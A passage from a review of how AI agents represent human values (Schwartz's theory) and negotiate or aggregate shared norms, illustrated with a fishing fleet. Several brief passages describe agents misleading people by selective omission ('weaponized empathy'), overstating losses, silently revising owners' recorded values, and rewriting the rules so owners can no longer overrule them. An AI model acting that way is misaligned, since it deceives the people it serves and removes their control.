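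Suppose Bob has never said what he thinks of closing the spawning ground, but Alice knows that he values a healthy fish stock at 10 and a collapsed one at 0. If he believes the closure would raise the chance of a healthy stock from 60% to 90%, the expected value rises from 6 to 9, so the closure is worth 3 to him. If he thinks it would make no difference, it is worth nothing to him, however much he cares about the fish. To estimate his view, Alice needs to know his beliefs about cause and effect as well as his values. TomAbd is better suited to representing those beliefs than a method that learns only a score for each option.

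De Font-Reaulx criticises the usual approach to learning values from behaviour for this reason. A utility function can record that Miriam values both the vaccination and her health, but not that she values the vaccination for the sake of her health. A program that learns only that she likes being vaccinated will make bad predictions if someone invents a pill that works better. His argument is philosophical and untested by experiment, and it assumes that people's values fit together fairly rationally. It also leaves open how negotiators should treat opposition based on a mistake. If Bob opposes the closure only because he is wrong about its effects, Alice could take his opposition as it stands or consider what he would want if he knew the facts.

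### Asking a language model what someone values

Alice could also use a language model to learn about Bob from what he writes. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people to chat with a bot about their daily lives for up to several weeks. Participants sent an average of about 159 messages each. A language model then used the chats to predict how each participant would answer Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which covers the 19 values of his later theory.

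The predictions agreed moderately with people's own answers but tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. An agent with this bias would probably offer Bob more freedom than he wants and take too little notice of local customs. When participants compared two charts of their values without knowing the source of either, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers. All the participants were in their twenties, and the researchers recruited them through personal and professional contacts, so the results might differ for other groups of people.

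Agreement with a questionnaire is also an imperfect test. *Value Portrait* (2025) treats people's answers to Schwartz's questionnaire as the truth about their values, because behaviour is an unreliable guide, but concedes that people may lack insight into themselves. In a negotiation, Bob also knows why Alice is asking, so he could get a better offer by exaggerating how much he minds earning less than she does.

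Even a moderately accurate model can be persuasive. By the end of the study, 13 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, although most had preferred their own chart. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of people to mislead them. Negotiating agents could mislead each other in a similar way without lying. If Alice's agent knows that Bob cares about nature, it can tell him that a rule protects the fish and leave out that it also favours her boat. Exanna's agents select their reasons by a similar procedure, and observers accept the private information in those reasons as true. Bob's agent would do better to forecast the rule's effects itself before agreeing.

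## Does Schwartz's theory do real work in these designs?

Alice's and Bob's agents can compare their owners' values only if both agents describe them in the same terms. Many designers take those terms from Schwartz, but they use different parts of his theory. Some use only his definition of a value as a general goal by which people judge actions and outcomes. Others use his list of ten values, or his later list of 19. A few also use his circle, which puts conflicting values on opposite sides. Evidence against the circle would not affect a design that uses only the definition.

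Montes needs only Schwartz's definition of values and says that she does not rely on his list of ten. Her formulas would work equally well for a value outside the list, such as punctuality. Serramia and colleagues' tables can also include any value a policymaker names, such as civility or timeliness, neither of which is among the ten. The list matters more to designers who need fixed categories, such as Chen and colleagues, who used the ten values as coordinates for a language model's answers.

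### Building the circle into an agent

Cranefield and colleagues use Schwartz's circle as a constraint on the designer, who should not make opposed values important at the same time. Their formula doesn't include the circle, so the designer has to apply the constraint when choosing targets and salience. Their own example doesn't seem to follow it, since all the values of their meal-ordering robot have the same target and salience, although some belong to self-enhancement and others to self-transcendence.

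*Simulations with Values* (Heidari, Jensen and Dignum, 2018) turns Schwartz's circle into numerical limits. Villagers in a simulated fishing village rate the importance of each of the ten values from 0 to 100. With the researchers' preferred setting, the ratings of neighbouring values can differ by at most 20 points, those of values two places apart by at most 40, and so on. Unless the modeller leaves one of them out, the ratings of two opposite values must add up to between 90 and 110, so a villager who rates universalism at 70 must rate power between 20 and 40.

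These limits help a modeller create a varied population without inventing ten unrelated numbers for each person, but they exclude some combinations of values that real people hold. If a villager rates benevolence at 80, the opposite value, achievement, can't exceed 30, and power, which is next to achievement, can't exceed 50. Nobody in the village can rate both benevolence and power at 80, yet Schwartz's experiment with money included a group who rated both high.

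Karanik, Billhardt and colleagues (2024), in *On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making*, use the circle when the agent chooses an action. Their agent considers how important each value is, how far an action promotes it, and how the values interact. The researchers illustrate the model with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez (2025), in *On the Quest for an NLP-Driven Framework for Value-Based Decision-Making*, extend it to 19 values and to actions that demote a value. In their version, the weight of two values together is

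joint weight = first weight + second weight + k × first weight × second weight

where k is −0.25 for values in the same quarter of the circle, +0.25 for values in opposite quarters, and 0 for values in adjacent quarters. Someone who cares about power probably also cares about achievement, so adding both weights in full would partly count the same motive twice. Few people care about both power and universalism, so an action that serves both gets extra credit.

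If an action promotes two values equally, its score is the amount of promotion times their joint weight. If it promotes one value more, the joint weight applies to the amount both values share, and the weight of the more promoted value alone applies to the rest. This method is called the Choquet integral.

Suppose a boat owner gives power a weight of 0.8, achievement 0.6 and universalism 0.5. He can either enter a contest for the largest catch or chair the committee that protects the spawning ground. Entering the contest promotes power and achievement by 0.5 each, while chairing the committee promotes power and universalism by 0.5 each.

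| | Contest | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Weights simply added | 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.70 | 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 |
| Weights adjusted for the circle | 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 | 0.5 × 1.40 = 0.70 |

The circle changes the agent's choice from the contest to the committee. This may not be an improvement, because Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez chose the figure of 0.25 themselves, and if the owner really cares more about the contest, the adjustment makes the agent give him the wrong advice.

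They tested their agents in a simulated British election. A language program estimated which values each main party promoted or demoted, based on a summary of the party's ideology. The researchers gave 200 agents left-wing or right-wing value profiles with small random variations, and 98% voted for the party that matched their profile. But the researchers had built the profiles from known links between values and party preference, so a high figure was likely. They also didn't run the election without the circle, so we can't tell whether it changed any votes.

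### How well the circle holds across countries

If the circle is correct, neighbouring values should correlate most strongly, and the correlations should weaken steadily towards the opposite side. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, checked this with 318 correlation tables covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. They sorted the tables into eight groups with similar patterns and tested whether each group fit a circle. The last column gives the estimated correlation between values at opposite points on the circle.

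| Main make-up of the group | People | Match with Schwartz's circle | Opposite values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic students | 11,152 | Roughly the right order, statistical fit unknown | −1.00 |
| Eastern Europeans in the European Social Survey | 74,136 | Fails | 0.11 |
| Many regions | 20,220 | Fails | 0.32 |
| Latin European and Latin American students | 18,615 | Good | −0.11 |
| Europeans in other surveys | 19,399 | Roughly the right order, poor statistical fit | −0.03 |
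| German-speaking and Nordic people in the European Social Survey | 86,337 | Good | −0.20 |
| Latin Europeans and people in English-speaking countries | 17,077 | Good | 0.04 |
| English-speaking countries and Latin America, mostly the older questionnaire | 4,743 | All ten values on one side | 0.62 |

The three groups that fit Schwartz's circle well contain about half the people, and the two that clearly don't fit it contain more than a third. In both of the groups that don't fit, the values form two blocks, one of openness and self-enhancement and the other of conservation and self-transcendence. These blocks match Schwartz's division between personal and social focus, so part of his structure still holds in these groups.

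Support for the circle is also weakest in the regions with the least data. Only eight of the 318 tables came from sub-Saharan Africa, and seven of those were in a failing group. However, Steinmetz and colleagues do not blame culture alone. The Portrait Values Questionnaire produced the circle more reliably than the older Value Survey, and respondents' age also affected the correlations. A designer has good reason to trust the order of the values if her users resemble the German-speaking samples, but otherwise she should check it before building it into an agent.

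### People with opposed values and acts that serve both

Even in the three groups that match well, the correlation between opposite values is close to zero. Respondents who call nearly everything important push all correlations upwards, so the true opposition may be stronger. Centring the scores removes this effect but pushes correlations downwards, because each person's centred scores add up to zero and a high score on one value has to come with lower scores elsewhere. If ten such scores vary equally, their correlations average −0.11 even when people answer at random.

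If the true correlation is −0.20 and the scores follow a bell curve, about 44% of people who are above average on one value are also above average on the opposite one. With a correlation of −0.50, the figure is still 33%. An agent that assumes its owner can't care about both values would misjudge many owners.

We can also infer little about a particular decision from a correlation across people. The correlation shows which values tend to matter to the same person, but one act may or may not serve two values, depending on the acts available. For example, owners who care about wealth may tend to care less about nature, but nets with a wider mesh could still protect young fish and increase next year's income, because that depends on how fish grow and not on what owners value.

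According to i2Insights' *Understanding values*, a summary of Schwartz's theory, people do not pursue competing values in a single act. The simulated fishing village contains a counterexample, because a villager can become a captain for the sake of power or universalism, which are directly opposed. Heidari and colleagues avoid the problem by crediting only the value the villager had in mind when he chose the job.

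Neighbouring values can also clash. In the rescue in closed waters, benevolence conflicted with protection of nature, which is part of universalism, benevolence's neighbour on the circle. The owner's agent could not have predicted this conflict from the circle, so it needed the table of what each option would do.

Psychologists have also mapped how individual people rank the ten values, and found clear circles in samples from Britain, the United States and Iran. So the circle reflects how people order their own priorities and doesn't just come from comparing different people. That makes it useful for guessing an unknown priority. If Alice knows that Bob puts tradition first, she can guess that he also cares about conformity, but she still has to work out how each fishing rule would affect either value.

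### How far values predict behaviour

A forecast of how skippers will respond to a rule could use their values if values predict behaviour. How well they do so depends on the value. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared people's values with common behaviours that express them in three studies:

- Stimulation and tradition had a strong relation to behaviour.
- Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction had a moderate relation.
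- Security, conformity, achievement and benevolence had only a marginal relation.

Montes's Alice and Bob judged the fishing rules by five values, including achievement, benevolence and conformity. An agent would probably predict Bob's behaviour poorly from those three.

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain the difference. When a group strongly expects something, people do it whatever their own values are. Seafarers generally expect each other to help a boat in distress, so a skipper who doesn't care much about benevolence will probably still help. Alice's agent would learn little about his values from watching him do so. A new norm could have the same effect, because the more firmly the fleet enforces a quota, the less an owner's compliance will depend on his concern for nature.

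A later study, *Values and behavior: Validating the refined value theory in Russia*, gives the theory more support. In it, 18 of the 19 values correlated more strongly with the behaviour chosen to express them than with any other behaviour, and all 19 correlated negatively with behaviours that express opposed values. So the circle describes broad patterns in what people do as well as in what they say matters to them. But these are correlations across people, and they don't rule out a single act that serves two opposed values.

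*Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (2022) reports that the link between a value and behavior is stronger among people who consider the value important. An agent can therefore predict more about an owner's behavior if the owner ranks nature first than if he ranks it last.

Tzeng and Dignum point out that values often influence behaviour indirectly, by shaping people's routines and norms. Heidari and colleagues likewise think people use values explicitly mainly for large decisions, such as changing jobs, while goals and norms govern everyday behaviour. For example, a skipper who chose fishing because he loves nature may still choose each day's spot out of habit.

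This is a stronger objection to predicting compliance from values than to judging norms by them. Bob can sincerely prefer a rule that produces equal incomes, even if nobody could infer that preference from how he fishes.

### Finding values in a particular context

Schwartz's values may also be too general for the decisions that agents face. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022), in *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, expect that ordinary people consulted about a switch to green energy would find it easier to choose between preserving the landscape and energy independence than between security and self-direction. Their answers would also tell policymakers more. Their method, Axies, finds such values in what people write about a topic:

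1. *Collecting opinions.* The researchers used 59,461 comments by Dutch citizens on lifting COVID-19 restrictions and 3,221 by residents of a Dutch municipality on its energy policy.
2. *Naming values.* Three people separately read comments and name the values behind them. For example, one comment was "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona", which suggests mental health. A program picks comments that differ as much as possible from those the group has already seen, so nobody has to read the whole collection.
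3. *Merging the lists.* The three people compare their values, beginning with the most similar pairs, and combine those that mean the same thing. They then write down the goal that defines each value.

Before they finish, participants in Axies check every value against five of the six features in Schwartz's definition of values. Axies omits the sixth, that a value applies beyond any particular situation, so it keeps most of his definition but replaces his list of values. Reading took each person a little over an hour, and merging took each group about two hours.

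Two groups produced a list of values for each topic. Two graduate students with policy backgrounds then rated how much knowing citizens' preferences about each value would help a policymaker. They did not know which list each value came from. For both topics, they rated the values found for that topic significantly higher than Schwartz's. The gap was larger for energy, a narrow topic to which much of Schwartz's list hardly applies, than for the pandemic, which affected most of life.

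Another 72 people, recruited online, judged how clear the values were and used them to label 100 comments on each topic. They found Schwartz's values about as clear as the pandemic values and clearer than the energy values. But when labelling, they used the context-specific values more often and agreed more about where those values applied. Agreement on Schwartz's values was poor on average, and only two of the ten reached what statisticians call fair agreement.

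The labelling test somewhat favours Axies because its lists came from the same collections as the comments. The energy lists, with 13 and 14 values, were also longer than Schwartz's, which gave people more labels to use. But length can't explain the whole result, because the pandemic lists had only 9 and 11 values and also did better than Schwartz's.

The values people identify with Axies depend partly on who reads the comments. For energy, one group listed "distrust" and "planning for rainy days", while the other listed "inevitability" and "free market economy". Liscio and colleagues consider the lists consistent because, for every value in one list, people applied a value from the other to some of the same comments. This is a weak test, since one shared comment is enough to pass it.

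For the fishery, a list with "healthy stock" and "equal time at the good spot" would be more useful than one with "universalism", because those terms are much closer to what a program can measure. But the owners would need a new list to negotiate over harbour fees, and an agent from another port might not recognise the terms. Unlike a list made for one fishery, Schwartz's list makes it possible to compare people across situations.

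### Schwartz's values in language models

Another practical advantage of Schwartz's list is that people have already labelled texts with it. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez trained their program on text fragments labelled to show which of the 19 values each one promotes or demotes. A team designing its own list would have to produce such data itself or rely on a general language model. In related work, *Value Lens* (de la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski, 2025) uses large language models to identify human values, so that an agent can assess its available actions.

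The training data don't guarantee good judgement. The program found values that the Conservative summary demoted, but none that the Labour summary demoted. As a result, simulated voters whose values fitted neither party well tended to vote Labour. An agent that chose fishing rules this way could favour whichever rule had the more agreeable description.

A model that can recognise each value won't necessarily reproduce the circle. The circle is a pattern of differences between many people's priorities, so a model would have to answer in the role of many different people, and their answers would have to correlate as real people's do. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, reports that prompting simulated people to reason more intensively made their values more polarised and the population less diverse, without making them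 more realistic.

Polarisation could make a simulated population match Schwartz's diagram more closely than a real one does. If every simulated owner cared about either power or universalism, the two values would be strongly negatively correlated, whereas the correlations among real people are close to zero. A designer who tested a rule on such a population would see too few owners who want both, and might reject a compromise that most real owners would accept.

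### From what people value to what agents should do

Philosophers have long objected to deriving what people ought to do from a description of what they do or want. Schwartz's theory describes which goals people hold and how they rank them, so the objection applies to it. Power is on Schwartz's list of values because people pursue status and control, but that doesn't show that they should pursue them or that an agent should help. If Bob ranks power first, an agent that follows his ranking will look for rules that let him control the other owners.

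In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) class Schwartz's theory with frameworks that describe the priorities of individuals and what people have in common. They put the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, which proposes moral standards for everyone, in a separate, normative category. They also reviewed 281 papers on making language technology behave in socially desirable ways. The papers rarely gave a theoretical reason for their design choices, and many did not specify what "desirable" meant.

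Designers can reply that they need a shared vocabulary, not a moral theory. Alice's agent has to represent Bob's wish for power to negotiate with him, even if Alice thinks the wish is bad. A list of only admirable values would give the agent a less accurate picture of Bob and probably lead to worse offers. Schwartz's list suits this purpose because it includes goals that people hold but might not defend.

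This reply is convincing as long as the agent only describes or compares values, but less so once a program searches for the norms that best promote them, because the ranking then determines how people must behave. Montes's claim that a norm is moral because it promotes the chosen values does more than supply vocabulary, and no survey could establish it. A designer who wants to disregard Bob's wish to control the others, or give it less weight than another owner's wish for equal treatment, will have to justify that choice on moral grounds.

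## Whose values should the norms serve?

A norm binds every boat in the fleet, including those whose owners would have chosen a different norm. Some procedure has to turn the owners' judgements into one rule, no matter how well the agents understand their owners' values. The simplest is to let one person decide, as the policymaker does in Serramia and colleagues' work. She can protect owners who would lose out in any bargain, and everyone knows who is responsible for a bad rule, but the owners have to accept her ranking of the values. The owners could instead combine their own values by a formula or let their agents negotiate.

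### Three owners and two rules

Suppose Alice, Bob and a third owner, Carol, have to choose between the first-come rule and turn-taking. Alice and Bob have fast boats and care mainly about achievement. Carol has a slow boat and cares mainly about equality. Each owner's agent scores both rules from −1 to +1 according to its owner's values.

| | First come | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.9 | 0.4 |
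| Bob | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Carol | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Lowest score | −0.5 | 0.2 |

The fleet adopts the first-come rule if the goal is the highest total, which is the utilitarian goal, and turn-taking if the goal is the best result for whoever does worst. That second goal, called maximin, comes from the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice.

Negotiation could lead to either rule. If a change needs everyone's consent, the fleet keeps its current rule unless the owners can trade concessions on something else. Alice and Bob have no reason to switch from first-come fishing to turns, and Carol will refuse to give up turns if the boats already take them.

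Using either the total or the lowest score means assuming that a point means the same on every owner's scale. That assumption is risky, since two owners' formulas for the same value can use different scales. Negotiation doesn't need it, because each owner compares the rules only on her own scale.

### Combining the values first

In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) combine people's values before anyone looks at a norm. They search for the consensus that lies closest to everyone's value system, where

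distance = [sum over all people and values of w × |person's score − consensus score|^p]^(1/p)

Here w is the person's weight, and the decision-maker chooses p. Suppose five owners with equal weights rate the importance of nature at 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9.

- With p = 1, the consensus minimises the total disagreement. It is the middle rating, 0.2.
- With p = 2, it is the average, 0.34.
- With p = ∞, it minimises the largest single disagreement. It is 0.5, halfway between the two extremes.

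Lera-Leri and colleagues call the first of these utilitarian and the last egalitarian. A higher p protects people with unusual values, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate. If the fifth owner claims a rating of 1 instead of 0.9, the consensus stays at 0.2 with p = 1, but rises from 0.5 to 0.55 with p = ∞.

They tried the method on 795 residents of a Dutch municipality, who had each divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices. A program had used their allocations and explanations to estimate how each resident ranked five values. With p = 1, cost-effectiveness and the preservation of nature tied for first. With p from 2 to 10, cost-effectiveness came first and nature second. With p = ∞, all five values tied. Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduced the largest disagreement from three places in the ranking to two, but raised the average disagreement by up to 8%.

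The resulting ranking can't help anyone choose a policy, because everything in it ties. Combining the residents' views on which values bear on which policies caused a similar problem. No link had majority support, so the consensus with p = 1 was that no value was relevant to any policy. With p = ∞, every link scored exactly one half. Only intermediate settings of p produced results that a policymaker could use.

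The second case study compared two values, religiosity and permissiveness, across 34 European countries. The table shows the consensus preference for religiosity, where a figure above 0.5 means that religiosity ranks above permissiveness.

| p | Every country counts equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

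With p = 1, the weights determine which value comes first and whether the consensus is in favor of parenthood by homosexual couples, which it is only when countries are weighted by population. With p = ∞, the weights drop out of the formula, and the result, 0.58, is the midpoint between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22. Every other country's value could change within that range without affecting the result.

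A norm can hurt one person most even when she shares the group's values. If Carol ranked achievement first, as Alice and Bob do, she would agree completely with the consensus, but the first-come rule would still leave her with the smallest catch because her boat is slow. To protect her, the fleet would have to compare how the rules affect each owner, as the table of three owners does.

Someone also has to choose p and the weights. Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how the consensus changes with p before choosing a setting, and they hope in later work to let each person choose a principle. Tzeng and Dignum are right that aggregation is a question of ethics and social choice, "not merely an optimization problem". The formula shows what each setting would do, but not which one would be fair for the fleet to use.

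### Limiting the largest loss

Agents can also compromise between the total and the worst-off. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) applies such a compromise to personal agents that act for one user but affect others. Elessar chooses actions, not norms, but a fleet could use the same rule to choose among candidate norms.

In their example, a phone app decides who may see where Frank is. Frank has promised his mother, Grace, to keep her informed, and he enjoys sharing his location publicly. He is in Times Square with his uncle Harold, who has forbidden him to publish Harold's whereabouts. For every person and value, the app computes

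loss = weight × (best possible utility − utility of this option) ÷ (best − worst possible utility)

It adds up the losses to get S and takes the largest as R. It then rescales both from 0 (the best option) to 1 (the worst) and picks the option with the lowest

Q = k × rescaled S + (1 − k) × rescaled R

where k sets how much the total matters compared with the largest loss. The table uses k = 0.5. The columns for Frank and Harold add up each person's losses from the published figures.

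| Share with | Frank's losses | Harold's losses | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

The app shares only with Grace. R is the largest loss to any one person on a single value, although Ajmeri and colleagues describe it as the worst individual regret. Frank loses 2 on pleasure, 2 on recognition and 1 on security, which is more in total than Harold loses under any option, but R counts only 2. If R measured each person's total loss, the app would share with everyone. The published choice may still be right, because Harold has forbidden the alternative, but the app doesn't reach it by protecting the person who loses most. A designer could also make a loss look smaller by splitting one value into two and dividing its weight between them.

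Ajmeri and colleagues tested Elessar on 580 simulated agents whose preferences came from a survey of 58 students. The agents moved between eight places, such as a library, an airport and a drug rehabilitation centre, and decided at each one who could see their users' location. Fairness in the table is 1 divided by the gap between the best and worst cumulative experience.

| Rule | Average experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
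|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Follow the phone owner's values | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Choose the most restrictive option | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Choose the option most people prefer | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Compared with majority choice, Elessar halved the worst loss and slightly raised the average. In a society where most people cared little about privacy, majority choice had a slightly higher average (1.387 against 1.383), but Elessar's worst case was still better.

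The paper treats majority choice as a form of utility maximisation, but a program that actually maximised total utility in each interaction would have an average at least as high as Elessar's. Without a comparison with such a program, these results don't show how much Elessar lowers average experience to protect the person who does worst. Ajmeri and colleagues also warn that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones. In the fleet, an agent that overstated its owner's losses would shift the decision in its owner's favour.

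### Negotiating the norms

The owners' agents could look for a compromise themselves instead of having one computed for the owners. *Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that negotiates norms with one other party. (Riad and colleagues' search method has the same name but is unrelated.) The agent takes the other side's latest offer and changes one part at a time: who the norm applies to, under what condition, which action it covers, or whether it authorises, forbids or commits someone to that action.

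Two owners might negotiate over the spawning ground like this:

1. The first proposes that any boat may enter.
2. The second changes the type of norm, so that no boat may enter.
3. The first restores the permission but adds a condition, so that any boat may enter when another is in distress.
4. The second narrows the subject to the nearest boat, and the first accepts.

Neither owner had this norm in mind at the start. Serramia and colleagues' program could have found it only if a policymaker had put it on the list.

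For each change, the agent adds the weights of the values that the change promotes and subtracts the weights of those it demotes. If an owner gives nature a weight of 0.6 and benevolence a weight of 0.4, completely closing the ground scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, because it protects the fish but blocks rescues. The score does not reflect how much a change helps or harms a value, so a small restriction can count as much as a large one.

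The agent opens with the offer that improves most on the other side's first proposal, and settles for fewer improvements as the deadline approaches. Among equally good offers, it picks the one most similar to the other side's last proposal. It accepts any offer at least as good as the one it was about to make.

Aydoğan and colleagues had 16 computer science students negotiate for a government agency that wanted access to patients' records. The software represented a hospital that put privacy first. Seven students had the demanding target of unconditional access, while the other nine could settle for access by a single officer in a national security case. Each student negotiated with both Nova and a simpler agent that conceded one step per round.

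| | Demanding target: Nova | Demanding target: simpler agent | Modest target: Nova | Modest target: simpler agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average result for both sides (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rounds | 8.7 | 11.0 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Student's rating of the agreement (0 to 10) | 6.4 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 4.6 |

The differences in joint results and number of rounds were not statistically significant. The higher ratings were significant only for students with the modest target, who also found Nova more cooperative and easier to follow. Three students in each group reached no agreement with the simpler agent, which lowered its average. According to the printed instructions, both groups also negotiated with Nova first, so the students may have been more tired, or harder to please, when they met the simpler agent. The study suggests that people can work with such a negotiator, but it involved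 only two parties and one norm. Five owners, each with a veto, would find it much harder to agree, though they could trade one norm for another.

Negotiation protects an owner from rules she hasn't accepted, but it doesn't make up for a weak bargaining position. Montes describes negotiation as a way of aggregating values whose result depends on how much power each agent holds. Under the first-come rule, Carol needs an agreement and Alice doesn't, so Alice can hold out for better terms. The way the owners set up the negotiation also matters, because with majority voting instead of a veto, Alice and Bob would impose the first-come rule whatever the starting point.

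Montes also suggests a way to describe what a community values after it has negotiated. She imagines a "socially equivalent agent", whose values would make the agreed norms the best possible ones, and calls its values the community's social values. She leaves open whether such an agent always exists and whether there is only one. Even if it exists, the name "social values" is misleading. When Alice wins the negotiation because her boat is faster, the imaginary agent will seem to value achievement, although Carol never came to value it and only gave in. An official who later used these "social values" to choose further norms would give Alice the same advantage again.

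### Changing the norms or changing the members

An agreement may not last, because members join and leave and their values change. In their 2026 paper on value-norm equilibrium, Ajmeri and colleagues propose managing these changes continuously. A society is in equilibrium when its norms and its members' values agree, so that people can follow the norms without acting against their values. Ajmeri and colleagues accept that coming close to equilibrium may be enough, and that some disobedience can be healthy.

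It distinguishes six kinds of misalignment, illustrated here with the fishery:

| What disagrees | Example |
|---|---|
| A member's actions and her own values | An owner who cares about nature uses fine nets |
| A member's actions and a norm | A boat exceeds its quota |
| A member's values and a norm | An owner who prizes independence must follow a timetable |
| A member's values and the society's values | One owner wants to protect the seabed in a fleet that doesn't care about it |
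| A norm and the society's values | A closure remains in force after the fish have moved elsewhere |
| A norm and what most members do | Nearly every boat ignores the speed limit |

Compliance alone is a poor measure of how well norms match members' values, since an owner may keep to a quota because she believes in it or because she fears the fine. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore want indices that combine signs such as repeated violations, open challenges to a norm, falling trust and a sense of unfairness. One index would cover each member and another would cover groups, with attention to minorities. A third would track whether misalignment is growing, shrinking or fluctuating.

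Two processes would reduce misalignment. In norm revision, the organisation changes its rules. In value reflection, members reconsider their priorities or recognise ones they had not noticed. The paper also describes two tipping points. At the first, changes in values force the organisation to revise its norms, for example when members lose confidence that it can keep them safe. At the second, a successful norm permanently changes what members value. Rules become irrelevant if they change too slowly and make coordination difficult if they change too fast.

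All of this is a research agenda. The paper has no formulas for the indices, no thresholds for the tipping points and no experiments, so its claim that a society can be steered to equilibrium is untested.

The agenda also carries a risk, since its abstract includes "influencing the values" of members among the ways to reach equilibrium. Suppose the fleet uses the first-come rule and a program looks for the way to reduce misalignment that lowers members' scores least. Switching to turns would lower Alice's and Bob's scores by 0.5 points each, while persuading Carol to care less about equality would leave their scores unchanged. If her score for the first-come rule then rises from −0.5 to +0.2, the total becomes 1.9, and the lowest score is as high as it would be under turn-taking. Maximin then gives no reason to prefer turns, even though Carol catches no more fish than before.

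Ajmeri and colleagues reply that reflection should be transparent, keep people involved, and respect autonomy and pluralism. They also argue that an organisation whose members never reconsider anything would have to keep adjusting its rules to passing demands. Some changes of mind are clearly good, for example when an owner learns that the closure protects her own future catch. Values also change without anyone planning it because, as Tzeng and Dignum point out, behaviour shapes values as well as being shaped by them.

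But the proposed trigger for reflection treats members unequally. An agent would start to reflect after repeatedly failing to find an action that satisfies both the norms and its owner's values. Under the first-come rule, this happens to Carol's agent and never to Alice's, so the pressure to reconsider falls on the people the norm already suits least. Carol's agent might also revise its record of her values when her views haven't changed. The paper says that agents should consult their owners "when necessary", which leaves the agent to judge when that is.

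To guard against both problems, the fleet could require Carol to confirm every change to her recorded values, and keep judging each norm by the values its members held before the norm came into force as well as by their current ones. If misalignment decreased only when measured by current values, the owners would know that the members had adapted to the norm. Carol could still change her mind, but the fleet could no longer count this as an improvement in its rules.

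### Who is responsible for the rules?

When agents negotiate norms and revise their records of people's values, it becomes harder to say who made a rule. Montes holds that people made it indirectly, because a human team decides which values matter and what they mean in a given setting, and the agents only pursue the resulting goals. The agents do build values into the norms they choose, but they do so because people have delegated that task to them. Montes does not consider this moral agency, which would require an agent to reason about values such as equality in the abstract and work out for itself which goals follow from them.

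She would not let agents learn these meanings, partly because people keep more control if designers supply them. She thinks only a person could interpret a surviving goal as expressing some value, even if the goals evolved in a simulation and nobody chose them.

One can no longer rule out moral agency in software on the ground that it can't connect abstract values to concrete goals. A language model can explain why benevolence calls for a rescue and suggest goals that would serve benevolence in a new setting. Whether this ability amounts to moral agency is a separate question.

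The case for human responsibility is the same no matter whose values the norms serve. Ajmeri and colleagues treat a person and her agent as a pair in which the person is accountable, and she becomes more accountable as the agent acts more autonomously. Nova's norms also specify who is accountable to whom. If the fleet authorises a boat to enter the spawning ground, the fleet is accountable when the boat can't get in.

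The contrary worry is that people can supply every value and still lose control of the rules. Montes acknowledges the concern that highly autonomous agents may hurt the people they are meant to serve, and answers that her agents use their autonomy to promote human values. But her designers control only what goes into the negotiation, so they don't control which norms result. Five owners could each approve their own agent's goals and still be bound by a norm that none of them would have proposed, such as confiscating the newest boat. Holding all five accountable would settle who pays compensation, but it would not have prevented the harm.

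Montes wants agents to adopt norms themselves so that the system can adapt quickly when values change. If the owners had to approve every norm, the system would adapt more slowly, but they could stop the confiscation before it happened. The owners might compromise by letting agents adjust quotas within fixed limits and keeping more serious decisions for themselves.

Rules for making rules need particular care. In Ostrom's framework, a deeper level of rules determines, for example, how many votes a new norm needs. Montes leaves this level out of her model but thinks agents could one day rewrite those rules too. An agent whose owner usually loses votes would have good reason to propose a lower threshold, and one whose owner has to approve every norm might propose dropping that requirement. Owners who want to keep the power to overrule their agents can't let the agents negotiate over it.

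## How the designs are tested and what the tests show

Before the owners let their agents adjust even a quota, they will want evidence that the resulting rules serve their values. Researchers have published many test results for the designs described so far, but the meaning of a good result can vary greatly with the kind of test.

| Kind of test | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open | Example |
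|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | The method can handle problems of that size | Whether the input and the chosen norms are any good | A solver that selects from 5,000 norms in minutes |
| Alignment score from the designer's own formula | The search found norms that do well on the formula | Whether the formula captures the value | The tax society's +0.95 for equality |
| Simulation of agents | What follows from the assumptions about the agents | Whether people or deployed agents behave that way | Elessar's smaller worst losses |
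| Comparison with people's behaviour or judgement | The model matches people on the point measured | Whether the match holds in other settings | Rankings of SAM's explanations |

High alignment scores are easy to misread. A fleet whose five owners are all equally poor scores +1 for equality on a formula based on the Gini index. The score is correct, but it doesn't measure whether the owners would consider the season good. Only the last kind of test can show that a model of values is wrong about people, and few studies include one.

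### People's play in the ultimatum game

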